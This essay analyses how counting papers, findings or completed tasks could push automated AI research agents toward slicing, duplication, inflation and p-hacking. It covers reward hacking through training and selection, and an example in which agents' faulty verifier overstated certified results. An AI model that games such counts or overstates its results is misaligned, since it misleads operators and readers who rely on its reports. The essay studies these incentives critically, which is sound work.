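# How output-count incentives might shape automated AI research agents

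## What is counted, and how a count reaches a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that does several steps of research by itself, such as choosing a question, running experiments and writing up the results. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it to work and decides what to do with its output. Operators need a way to tell whether an agent is doing well, and the easiest is to add up what it produces, such as papers, findings or completed tasks. This total is an output count if it ignores the value of each item. Universities and governments have judged human scientists by similar totals, and critics say scientists responded by splitting, repeating and overstating their results. The question is whether research agents will do the same.

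Suppose an agent spends a weekend on one study, testing whether deleting near-identical documents from a language model's training data makes the model more accurate in law, medicine, programming and arithmetic. Accuracy in medicine rises by one percentage point. In each of the other subjects, the agent finds no detectable effect (a null result). It can write one paper reporting that deletion helped slightly in one subject out of four, or it can write a paper for each subject and have four times the output count for the same research.

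Agents can already do the labour in this example. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, did all the engineering without human help, and produced complete manuscripts. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the manuscripts and rejected both. The models in that test, at least, could produce finished papers more easily than good ones, and a bare count of papers is most misleading when that is true.

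### Slicing, duplication, inflation and p-hacking

Slicing, or salami slicing, means dividing one piece of research into several outputs to raise the count. Elsherif, in *Salami slicing*, a glossary entry for researchers, describes the practice as often post hoc, meaning that the scientist looks for ways to divide a single study after collecting the data. This mainly harms meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, because a reader who cannot see that four papers share one dataset will treat them as four independent pieces of evidence. Dividing a study is not always wrong. If four papers each name the shared experiment and cite the other three, readers can put the study back together. In the weekend example, though, someone who finds only the medicine paper sees a gain and does not learn that the same change did nothing elsewhere.

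Duplication means reporting a result as new when it repeats one's own earlier result or someone else's. The agent duplicates its own work if it reruns its medicine comparison a week later and writes it up under another title as a discovery. It can also duplicate another group's work, for example by presenting a deletion method they published years ago as its own invention. Repeating an experiment is good practice if the repetition is disclosed in the paper. Duplication can be unintentional, since an agent may have no record of the earlier work.

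Inflation means presenting a result as stronger, more novel or more certain than the work supports. The claim "Deletion reliably improves medical accuracy" would be inflation if it rested on a single training run. The most extreme form is fabrication, such as a table of numbers from an experiment the agent never ran.

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Say the agent scores its arithmetic results in twenty different ways. If deletion has no effect and the twenty scores are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The resulting paper can mislead readers even if every number in it is true, because it leaves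 out the other nineteen analyses. Those would appear only in the run log, the full record of what the agent did, including its code and discarded experiments.

Which of these practices raises an agent's score depends on what earns a point. Slicing and duplication raise a count of papers. If only positive findings count, the three null results earn nothing, so the agent has an incentive to p-hack them until one turns positive. Some operators might count only papers that pass an automated reviewer, a language model that scores or judges research papers, and the incentive is then to do whatever helps a paper pass. These are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding behaviour in AI systems reward hacking, which means scoring well on the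 measure used as a reward without doing what its designers wanted it to capture.

### Four routes from a count to an agent

A count can change the agent itself through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is the number of papers, a few of a thousand attempts at the weekend study will happen to end in four short papers, and those will score highest. After enough rounds, the agent will usually produce four short papers, and it may well keep doing so for a later operator who never mentions counting. Rewarding quality instead requires a judge that can recognise it. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automated judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They could not establish that they had one, because both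 of their agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

In selection, the operator runs many agents, or one agent many times, and keeps the runs that score best, without changing the model. Suppose that of a hundred runs of the weekend study, ninety-five produce one paper and five produce four. An operator who keeps the top five by paper count keeps only sliced work, even though nothing taught the agents to slice. Developers already select on other scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, builds a branching archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and keeps agents according to their results on two programming tests. AIDE2, from the company Weco, tries out changes to an automated experimenter and keeps those that raise its benchmark scores. These systems show that a score can shape agents through selection, but they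 provide no evidence about slicing because neither selects on the number of papers or findings.

The most visible route is an instruction in the prompt to produce ten findings, or positive ones. It may also be the least dependable. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how many pages to write. They were also told to write one paper good enough for a leading conference, and they fell short of that standard. An instruction to write ten papers would be much easier to meet, because it sets a quantity rather than a standard of quality.

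Finally, operators have their own incentives to increase the count. A scientist up for promotion or a start-up looking for investors may divide an agent's single honest paper into four by hand. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that as the cost of producing plausible papers approaches zero, incentives shift toward quantity and the gaming of metrics. Because papers stand in for reputation and funding, they warn, publication counts may stop reflecting scientific progress. They call their position intentionally exaggerated, so it is better read as an upper bound on the danger than as a forecast.

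A scientist who slices usually wants something, such as a job or a grant, but training and selection can both fill an operator's files with sliced papers even if the agent has no ambition and no representation of the count. The remedy depends on which route is at work. An operator can delete a bad instruction in a minute. A trained habit survives a change of prompt, so correcting it probably means changing the reward and training again. The evidence of selection is in the runs that the operator threw away, which an outsider can check only if someone kept the run logs. If the operator does the slicing personally, improving the agent won't stop it.

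### What people counted in 2026

The number of accepted papers is the count closest to the one that human research careers depend on. Sakana, an AI company, submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 system for blind review at a 2025 conference workshop. One cleared the acceptance threshold and was then withdrawn under a prior agreement. This result is interpretable because the number of attempts is known, but Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can just as easily submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Such reporting is more misleading because acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. As in p-hacking, enough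 attempts make a chance success likely. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of getting in, a developer who submits twenty of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

Security researchers count vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. If programmers have copied one faulty function into five products, researchers can count it as one flaw or as five. In a simple count, a trivial flaw also adds as much to the total as a dangerous one.

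In mathematics, the unit counted is either the open problem or the paper about it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the batch contained 722 preprints on 372 problems. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The same release can therefore be counted as 722 papers, 372 problems with progress, or progress on roughly 9% of the problems attempted. The papers also took little work to produce. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that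 the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Even the number of failures in that release depends on whether one counts manuscripts or errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of one sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of this is evidence of slicing, since a hard problem can properly fill two papers and nothing in these accounts ties any reward to the number of manuscripts. OpenAI also published statistics on the number of problems attempted and released computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, which a bare count omits.

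AI companies count the tasks their own agents complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. In October 2026, those agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

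Counting completed tasks requires someone to decide what "completed" means. In a September report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and that its charts left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI has since updated its method, and it cautioned in November that researchers may have changed what they delegate. That caution matters because success rates differed widely by task. Between August and October, they ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An operator who delegates equal numbers of those two tasks would see a success rate of 52%. With three monitoring tasks for every serving task, the rate would rise to 65.5%, even though the agents were no better than before.

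Tasks can be sliced as well as papers. At OpenAI's October rates, splitting one six-hour task into two three-hour tasks raises the expected number of completions from 0.35 to 0.92. If the halves succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing both, which is what the researcher needed, is only 21%. Real halves would tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance is probably higher, but the expected count would still more than double for the same work. These figures are calculated from published rates; OpenAI has not reported that anyone split tasks this way.

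### Progress reports and rewards

OpenAI published its task figures to inform the public about how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has the same purpose, and one of its measures is an index of the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The index weights each task by the human working time it represents, so splitting a task into smaller ones gains nothing. Two three-hour tasks weigh the same as one six-hour task. However, the weighting also creates an incentive to inflate the time estimates, and some of the ratings behind the index come from Claude.

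A count in a progress report becomes a reward for an agent only when it is used in training or to decide which runs an operator keeps. This could easily happen, since a classifier that grades finished tasks for a chart could also grade them for reinforcement learning. A published count can also influence the operator. OpenAI had announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in that month said its measurements showed it had met the goal. A company with a public target has some reason to prefer tasks and definitions of success that raise the number. OpenAI's warnings about its own figures are evidence that it did not do this, but they cannot settle the question.

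Laboratories disclose little about what they reward. The nearest evidence of this comes from a different subject, the evaluation group METR's examination of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and the details of a training reward are plausibly such information. To find out whether a count has shaped a research agent, outsiders therefore have to study the agent's behaviour, or train their own agents and vary the reward.

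## The case that agents will repeat the distortions of human science

Few people have run experiments of that second kind, so the prediction that agents will slice, duplicate and inflate rests mostly on mathematical models. Researchers built most of these models to explain human workers and scientists. The models carry over to AI better than one might expect because they require a score, a limited budget and somebody who acts on the score, but not greed or dishonesty. However, none of them uses data from research agents, and each depends on an assumption that a critic can reasonably reject. The models also cannot show whether scientists changed their work when governments paid them per publication, which requires historical evidence.

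### Effort moves to the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Standard economic models of the time could not represent the critics' worry because they assumed the worker had only one task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

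Suppose a teacher's fatigue depends only on total hours worked. The teacher then spends each hour on whatever pays most, so if test scores earn a bonus and curiosity earns nothing, every hour goes to test scores, however small the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus. They prove this for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, in a job that is worthless without attention to detail. The fixed wage works because, in their model, people enjoy working up to a point and will divide that much effort as the client wishes.

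A research agent divides its computing time between a measured task, finishing papers, and unmeasured ones, such as repeating an experiment with different random starting values and searching for earlier work on the same idea. Even without trying to mislead anybody, an agent that skips the repeat runs will sometimes inflate its results by reporting a fluke as a finding. If it skips the search, it will sometimes duplicate earlier work.

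Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalise this translation. They replace the worker's tiredness with a fixed budget of computation, and assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities. The weights depend on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the score instead of the operator's real aims. A quality that is worth w to the operator and earns a reward of r has a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, so one that earns no reward has a weight of only (1 − λ)w. They prove that whenever λ is above zero, the agent's allocation is worse for the operator than the best one available, because unrewarded qualities carry too little weight.

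The proof gives the direction of the distortion but not its size, and the size matters. As an illustration, suppose an agent has 100 hours of computing to divide between writing papers and checking them. The operator values both equally, only papers earn a reward (with r equal to w), and the quality of each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The agent spends 50 hours on checking at λ = 0, 47 at λ = 0.05, 20 at λ = 0.5 and about one at λ = 0.9. Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", and in their model that is true even at λ = 0.05, where hardly anyone would notice the three-hour drop in checking.

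They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact and need a separate check. If every pair interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects of quality to evaluate, and one with 20 tools has at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of these aspects that the operator checks shrinks toward zero. The argument is plausible for a system that searches the literature, writes code, runs it and plots the results. It is less convincing if one capable judge can check many of these aspects at once.

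Both models assume that the tasks compete for effort, which a critic would challenge first. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the conclusion reverses if the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. Rewarding the measured task then helps the unmeasured one too. Some research tasks are complements; for example, an agent that writes reliable code will finish more papers and also make fewer errors. But repeating a finished experiment uses computing time that could have gone into the next paper.

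### Cheap writing and the number of slices

Competition for effort explains why an agent might neglect its checks. Slicing has a simpler cause, which is that dividing up a finished project costs very little. Say an operator earns a reward r for each accepted paper and pays f to write one up. Cutting the project into n papers makes each one thinner, so suppose that reviewers accept each with probability 1 − 0.1n. The expected profit is

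n(1 − 0.1n)r − nf,

which is highest at n = 5(1 − f/r). These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the results for two writing costs.

| Papers from one project | Chance of acceptance, each | Expected acceptances | Profit if f = 0.6r | Profit if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.3r | 0.9r |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4r | 1.6r |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 0.3r | 2.1r |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4r |
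| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | −0.5r | 2.5r |
| 6 | 40% | 2.4 | −1.2r | 2.4r |

The best number of papers to split the research into is two when writing up each one takes effort worth 60% of the reward, and five when writing takes no effort. The research, the reward and the reviewers' standards are the same in both cases, so easier writing alone is enough to increase slicing. It also adds to the reviewers' work, since they read five papers instead of two and reject an average of 2.5 instead of 0.4.

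For people, f has been substantial. *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* (2022), a critique of publishing habits in natural language processing, assumes a week of full-time writing per paper and calls that conservative. At that rate, the field's most prolific author, with 16 papers in a year, would spend nearly a third of the year writing. The same critique reports that, despite the extra writing, some researchers split the work of one substantial paper into two to five thinner ones. The match with the table is a coincidence. For agents, f is close to zero. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, goes as far as to say that polished manuscripts "now cost nothing to produce".

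*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) reaches a similar result for a whole field. In its model, each author gets a private benefit from every paper, for example because hiring committees count publications, and a further benefit if readers use it. Halving the effort of writing a paper doubles the number each author writes. This applies even to authors whom everyone ignores, who would write nothing without the private benefit. The number of papers that readers have time to check stays the same. If a field can check 1,000 papers a year and its output grows from 2,000 to 20,000, the share it checks falls from half to 5%. Readers in the model respond by ignoring unknown authors and trusting famous ones without checking, so a well-known laboratory could publish its agents' sliced papers with little scrutiny.

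The benefit of slicing depends heavily on how reviewers treat thin papers, and the 0.1 in the acceptance formula is a guess. If the chance of acceptance fell three times as fast, as 1 − 0.3n, the best number of papers would be two, even if writing took no effort. If it fell half as fast, the best number would be ten. The evidence is limited and comes from people. Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) described shorter papers as "easier to get published", which would mean that the first few cuts carry no penalty. But one of them said that colleagues gossip about anyone who slices for two or three years in a row. An agent has no such reputation to lose, though its operator does. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in scholarly publishing, says that redundant or overlapping work can become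 harder to identify when papers are easier to produce. If so, the penalty for slicing weakens as writing gets easier.

The calculation also assumes that five thin papers contain no more knowledge than one thick one, and that a thin paper earns the full reward. In a later interview study, *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021), astronomers approved of splitting results when this got findings to colleagues sooner or brought useful feedback, and objected when the only purpose was a higher count. An operator could also divide the reward r among the papers from one project, which would make a single paper the best choice even if writing took no effort. But someone would have to recognise that the papers came from the same project, and simply counting papers does not include that step.

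### False findings without cheating

Slicing can multiply true results as easily as false ones, so inflation needs a separate argument. The simplest is a probability calculation. Suppose an agent tests twenty unrelated ideas, all wrong, and runs one proper analysis of each at the 5% significance level. It has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, the same as the agent that scored its arithmetic results in twenty ways, but this agent has not p-hacked. It will get one false positive on average, and has a 26% chance of two or more. If only positive findings count, the operator receives a paper about the false positive, and the null results stay in the run log.

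A person might need years to test twenty ideas, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments in six days. If agents test a thousand wrong ideas with a 5% false-positive rate, they can expect fifty false positives, and a reviewer could find nothing wrong with any of the analyses.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show how rewarding publication can make this worse over time. They simulate 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, and one in ten of the hypotheses is true. All the scientists are honest. New positive results always get published and new negative results never do. Laboratories differ in effort, meaning the rigor of their methods. More effort leads to fewer false positives but also fewer studies, because careful work takes longer.

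Their formulas show why careless laboratories publish more. In one version of the model, careful and careless laboratories both detect 80% of real effects. Careful laboratories have a false-positive rate of 5% and begin a study in 62.5% of time periods, while careless ones have a false-positive rate of 20% and begin a study in 76.5%. Over a thousand periods, if every study tests a new hypothesis, a careful laboratory publishes about 78 positive results, of which 28 are false. A careless one publishes about 199, of which 138 are false, so anyone who counts papers will think it two and a half times as good. The careless laboratory also makes slightly more true discoveries, 61 against 50, because it works faster.

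The simulation then adds selection. In each period one laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of the highest-scoring laboratory in a random sample of ten, with small random changes. Effort falls steadily and the share of false discoveries rises. This happens because laboratories with sloppier methods are copied more often, even though no scientist in the model decides to cut corners or responds to the incentive.

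Replication, the obvious remedy, did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under generous conditions. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the points it had gained from that finding. Requiring half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but did not change where it ended. With enough replication, careful laboratories scored higher than careless ones on average. But the highest scores went to a few careless laboratories that were lucky enough to escape detection, and their methods spread because the model copies the highest scorers.

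Selection from the extreme of the distribution is the part of the model that transfers best to agents. An operator who runs a hundred agents and keeps the top five is selecting in the same way. Spot checks could lower the average score of careless agents and still leave some of them in the top five. The model's other ingredients, variation and inheritance, are present too. Agents vary because of their prompts, their settings and chance, and a copied agent inherits its methods more exactly than a student inherits a supervisor's. A generation of agents could last hours rather than the length of a scientific career. Developers already improve coding agents by selecting on benchmark scores, so an operator would only need to select on output counts instead.

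Some evidence suggests that selection of this kind has affected human science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over those decades despite statisticians' continued complaints. Selection would explain this, but so would the cost of recruiting more participants, and Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Higginson and Munafò (2016) reach a similar result without modelling evolution in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*. They calculate that the best strategy for a scientist's career is to chase new results with many small studies that have only 10% to 40% power. About half of the studies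 published by such a scientist would report wrong conclusions.

The simulation's result depends on the assumptions that new null results are worthless and that success means the number of publications. Smaldino and McElreath concede that real careers also depend on other things and that many scientists do rigorous work. An operator is freer than a university to drop both assumptions, by giving credit for null results or by scoring agents on data they have never seen. Operators can also replicate more studies. Smaldino and McElreath call replicating every published study several times ideal but implausible, but it is feasible, though expensive, for experiments that run entirely on a computer.

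### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers who can adapt their standards, unlike the reviewers discussed so far, whose standards were fixed. Authors in this model choose between acceptance-oriented research, designed to pass review, and exploratory research, which is riskier but may contribute more. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and superficial assessment, which relies on easily observed signs of quality such as polish and familiar structure. Both authors and reviewers can be people or machines, and in each role the practice that brings greater rewards spreads.

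Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that are superficial. Two payoff differences drive the model:

- For authors, the advantage of acceptance-oriented over exploratory work is α + βy.
- For reviewers, the advantage of superficial over careful assessment is γ + κx.

Here α is authors' advantage from acceptance-oriented work when all reviewing is careful, and β is how much that advantage grows as superficial reviewing spreads. γ is reviewers' advantage from superficial assessment when all research is exploratory, and κ is how much that advantage grows as acceptance-oriented papers accumulate and make careful reading more burdensome. If β and κ are positive, authors switch to acceptance-oriented work once y exceeds −α/β, and reviewers switch to superficial assessment once x exceeds −γ/κ.

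The community has two stable outcomes if α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive. Under these conditions, exploration and careful review are each the better choice when everyone in the other group behaves well, and the worse choice when everyone in the other group behaves badly. In the good outcome, all authors explore and all reviewers review carefully. In the bad outcome, all authors do acceptance-oriented work and all reviewers review superficially. Nobody in the bad outcome gains by being the only one to change, because an exploratory author would face superficial reviewers and a careful reviewer would face many acceptance-oriented papers.

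Liu and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers, not estimates from data. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, and the model deducts 0.2 for exploratory work and 0.1 for acceptance-oriented work, whether or not the paper is accepted. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while superficial reviewers accept 45% and 65%. Under careful review, the expected payoff is therefore 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 for exploratory work and 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 for acceptance-oriented work. Under superficial review, the payoffs are 0.25 and 0.55. If y is the share of reviews that are superficial, acceptance-oriented work has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4y, so authors begin to switch to it once y passes 0.25. For reviewers, Liu and colleagues assume that superficial review has an advantage of −0.2 + 0.4x, where x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented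 work, so reviewers begin to switch once x passes 0.5. A community that starts with both shares at 10% returns to exploratory work and careful review, while one that starts with both at 80% gets stuck with acceptance-oriented work and superficial review.

Counting papers would not distinguish the two outcomes, since reviewers accept 65% of submissions in both. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. But that loss depends on the assumed value of 0.6. When Liu and colleagues set it to 1.2 instead, the supposedly bad outcome produced more value than the good one.

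Faster production has a stronger effect. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, they earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 under fully careful review, against 0.45 for exploration. The good outcome is then no longer stable, even though reviewing has not deteriorated. This case is the model's closest match to a research agent that writes quickly. Total accepted value per author rises from 0.65 to 0.78 because there are twice as many papers. Whether the change is a loss overall depends on how much work it takes to review the papers and find the good ones.

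In the model, one way out of the bad outcome is to have outsiders audit submissions carefully. With these numbers, auditing more than 75% of submissions makes exploration the better choice whatever the other reviewers do. Another way is to reward careful reviewing, and a reward above 0.2 in the model's units is enough. The reward can be temporary. Starting with both shares at 80%, a reward of 0.3 for 43 time units (which do not correspond to months or years) moved the community far enough for good practice to sustain itself afterwards. Weaker measures may fail to rescue a community that is already unhealthy, though they can protect one that is still healthy.

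An operator can reproduce this whole loop in-house. If a cheap automated reviewer superficially judges everything the agents write, then y is close to 1 from the first day, and agents trained on its verdicts will drift toward acceptance-oriented work. Only measurement can show how far actual agents have drifted. Liu and colleagues describe the model as "a warning mechanism rather than forecasting a particular conference", and they say that it cannot show where any real community stands or when it might tip.

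The easiest assumption to challenge is that κ is positive, meaning that more acceptance-oriented work makes superficial review more tempting. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, give a reason to believe it. Most journals don't pay reviewers, so they cannot raise wages to recruit more when submissions surge. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that automation could also make careful checking quicker, and when they set κ to zero, both communities they tested ended up with careful review. Kuhle's model also depends on how automation affects checking. In it, cheaper AI research leads readers to check a wider range of authors only if the cost of checking falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. That may already be happening in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. It is harder to see how it would happen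 when the problem with an experiment is that the agent left out nineteen others.

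## The case that the comparison with scientists misleads

A critic can accept all of this mathematics and still reject the prediction for any of three independent reasons, each of which leads to a different remedy. The models may apply only to people with careers, which agents don't have. The trouble may lie with the employers and funders who count papers. Or thin and repetitive papers may mainly hurt human readers, and software may soon do most of the reading.

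### Agents have no careers

Scientists publish partly for the rewards. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, borrow a distinction between three of them: the satisfaction of solving a puzzle, recognition from peers, and money. An agent that turns the weekend study into four papers gets none of these. It isn't up for promotion, and it gains nothing that outlasts the run. On this view, studying scientists' incentives does little to help predict what agents will do.

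Some causes of bias in human science weaken when an agent does the work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes markets in which AI agents and people would trade research ideas and data. It points out that scientists leave null results unpublished partly because writing a paper takes time they could spend on something else. An agent could automatically, and with few resources, write up null results such as the three in the weekend study.

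Developers can also retrain an agent, penalising every overstated claim that a grader detects. A university can't do this with its professors, although it can change what it pays them for.

The reply is that training and selection can produce the same behavior in agents that ambition produces in scientists. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, selection alone spread careless methods among honest scientists. An agent can also pick up the habits of people who did have careers. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that the shortage of published null results already biases prototype research agents toward positive findings.

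Honesty training is an advantage, but how well it works depends on the grader. Suppose an overstated claim adds 0.2 to an attempt's score by impressing a reviewer, and the score drops by 1 if the grader catches it. Training will favour overstatement unless the grader catches more than one case in five. Slicing one study into four thin papers is even harder to train away by penalising false claims, because every sentence in them can be true. The developer would have to reward something more specific, such as naming the other three papers in each one.

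An agent has no career, so it also lacks the restraint of having a reputation to lose. Gusev and Bernal Neira answer that developers can measure an agent's record directly, and that a measured record is a firmer basis for trust than a reputation that people rarely check. This is a good answer if someone actually measures the record.

Agents could also come to have careers. In the markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose, agents would have reputations, and their discoveries would earn royalties. Institutions could also earn fees for sharing null results, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that some might run large numbers of meaningless experiments to collect the fees. So even fees meant to correct publication bias could end up rewarding volume.

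### The people who count are to blame

Other critics blame the people who choose these rewards. In their view, an agent writes forty thin papers because its operator wants forty, and it would try to write one good paper if the operator wanted that. They conclude that the remedy is to change hiring, funding and laboratory targets, and that the agent's character hardly matters.

The best illustration is an experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University ran in 2026. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, such as a single topic or a whole field, and told them to make progress and not stop. They supplied papers and software but no scientific ideas. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimization theory and physical science.

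Of those 45 potential papers, 22 were complete drafts and 14 existed only as notes. The other nine were combined in one long document because Gusev and Bernal Neira had asked for a summary of that area instead of separate papers. If the operators had asked for separate papers, the same results could have become 31 drafts, raising the output count by 41% without any new research.

This is an anecdote about two operators, not a controlled test. The prompts also put importance and usefulness above the number of results, so the experiment cannot show what agents do when they are rewarded for volume. It does show that an output count can depend heavily on a decision the agents did not make.

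Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that institutions should stop using publication counts in hiring, promotion, grants and rankings. A paper used to be evidence that somebody had spent months on a problem and checked the answer, but it may not be evidence of either when agents do the work. They would instead judge a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by how thoroughly someone has checked it. They also say that a researcher who avoids agents will compete for jobs with people whose output is many times larger. As long as employers count publications, even a scientist who dislikes thin papers has a reason to produce them.

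Readers who face forty thin papers have the same problem whether the agent or its operator decided to write them. If a developer has already trained an agent on paper counts, reforming university promotion rules does not undo that training. Reform is also slow. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, a prominent statement against judging scientists by publication metrics, dates from 2012, and Gusev and Bernal Neira are still asking institutions to stop counting papers. They observe that institutions take years to change, while models change within months.

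It is also unclear what should replace the count. Gusev and Bernal Neira say they don't know how to reward checking, since paying people for the amount they check would encourage them to approve work they haven't read. They want the basic unit of publication to be a single claim with a record of its checks. That would make it pointless to split one study into several papers, but an employer could count claims just as easily.

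A count of checked claims is also unreliable if the checker is faulty. In one of their projects, the agents wrote software that computed bounds on the solutions of optimization problems and produced a certificate for each bound, which a separate program could verify. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the verifying program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the repair, only 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. The first count was 43% higher than the number of old bounds that passed, even though nobody had rewarded the agents for a high number. The audit did not show that any bound was false.

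Blaming the operator is therefore more useful as advice than as a prediction of how agents will behave. Employers can stop counting papers without understanding how agents work, and doing so removes one reason to ask for forty of them. But it doesn't follow that agents will behave well unless the operator's request is the only thing that makes them slice a study into several papers. A direct test would give one agent the same finished study several times, asking sometimes for as many papers as possible, sometimes for one good paper, and sometimes just for a report. If the agent sliced the study only when asked for many papers, the critics would be right about that agent.

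### Small findings for machine readers

Both arguments so far accept that forty thin papers are a bad result, but this is less obvious if software reads the papers. A person has to find and read each one, but a program can collect hundreds of small findings and put them back together.

Long before research agents existed, some researchers wanted to publish science in the smallest possible pieces. A nanopublication is a single machine-readable statement, published with a record of where it came from. Groth, Gibson and Velterop presented an early model in *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010). Part of their motivation was that the same statement appears in so many places that it becomes hard to tell who deserves credit for it and how good the evidence is.

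The original format required authors to write their findings in a formal language. Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications*, proposed using English sentences that meet four conditions:

- Atomic: the sentence expresses one thought that an author cannot practically break down further.
- Independent: it makes sense on its own, without phrases such as "this effect".
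- Declarative: it is a complete sentence that could be true or false.
- Absolute: it leaves out how certain the claim is and how anyone discovered it.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example sentence "Malaria is transmitted by mosquitoes." The degree of certainty goes into the attached record. Software then groups sentences that seem to mean the same thing, and users remove the wrong matches. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a researcher whose experiment happens to produce weak evidence that a gene speeds up a disease. She publishes this in a few minutes, and anyone who later asks about the gene sees her result beside all the other evidence for and against. They add that publishing the result might help her citation record.

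This takes slicing to its limit, but does so openly. The weekend study would become four nanopublications, and a program searching for evidence on whether deletion helps would retrieve the three null results along with the gain in medicine. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a larger package for agent readers, containing the reasoning, the code, the raw outputs behind each claim and a map of the failed experiments. An agent that scored its arithmetic results in twenty ways and reported one would have to include the other nineteen, though someone would still have to check that the map was complete.

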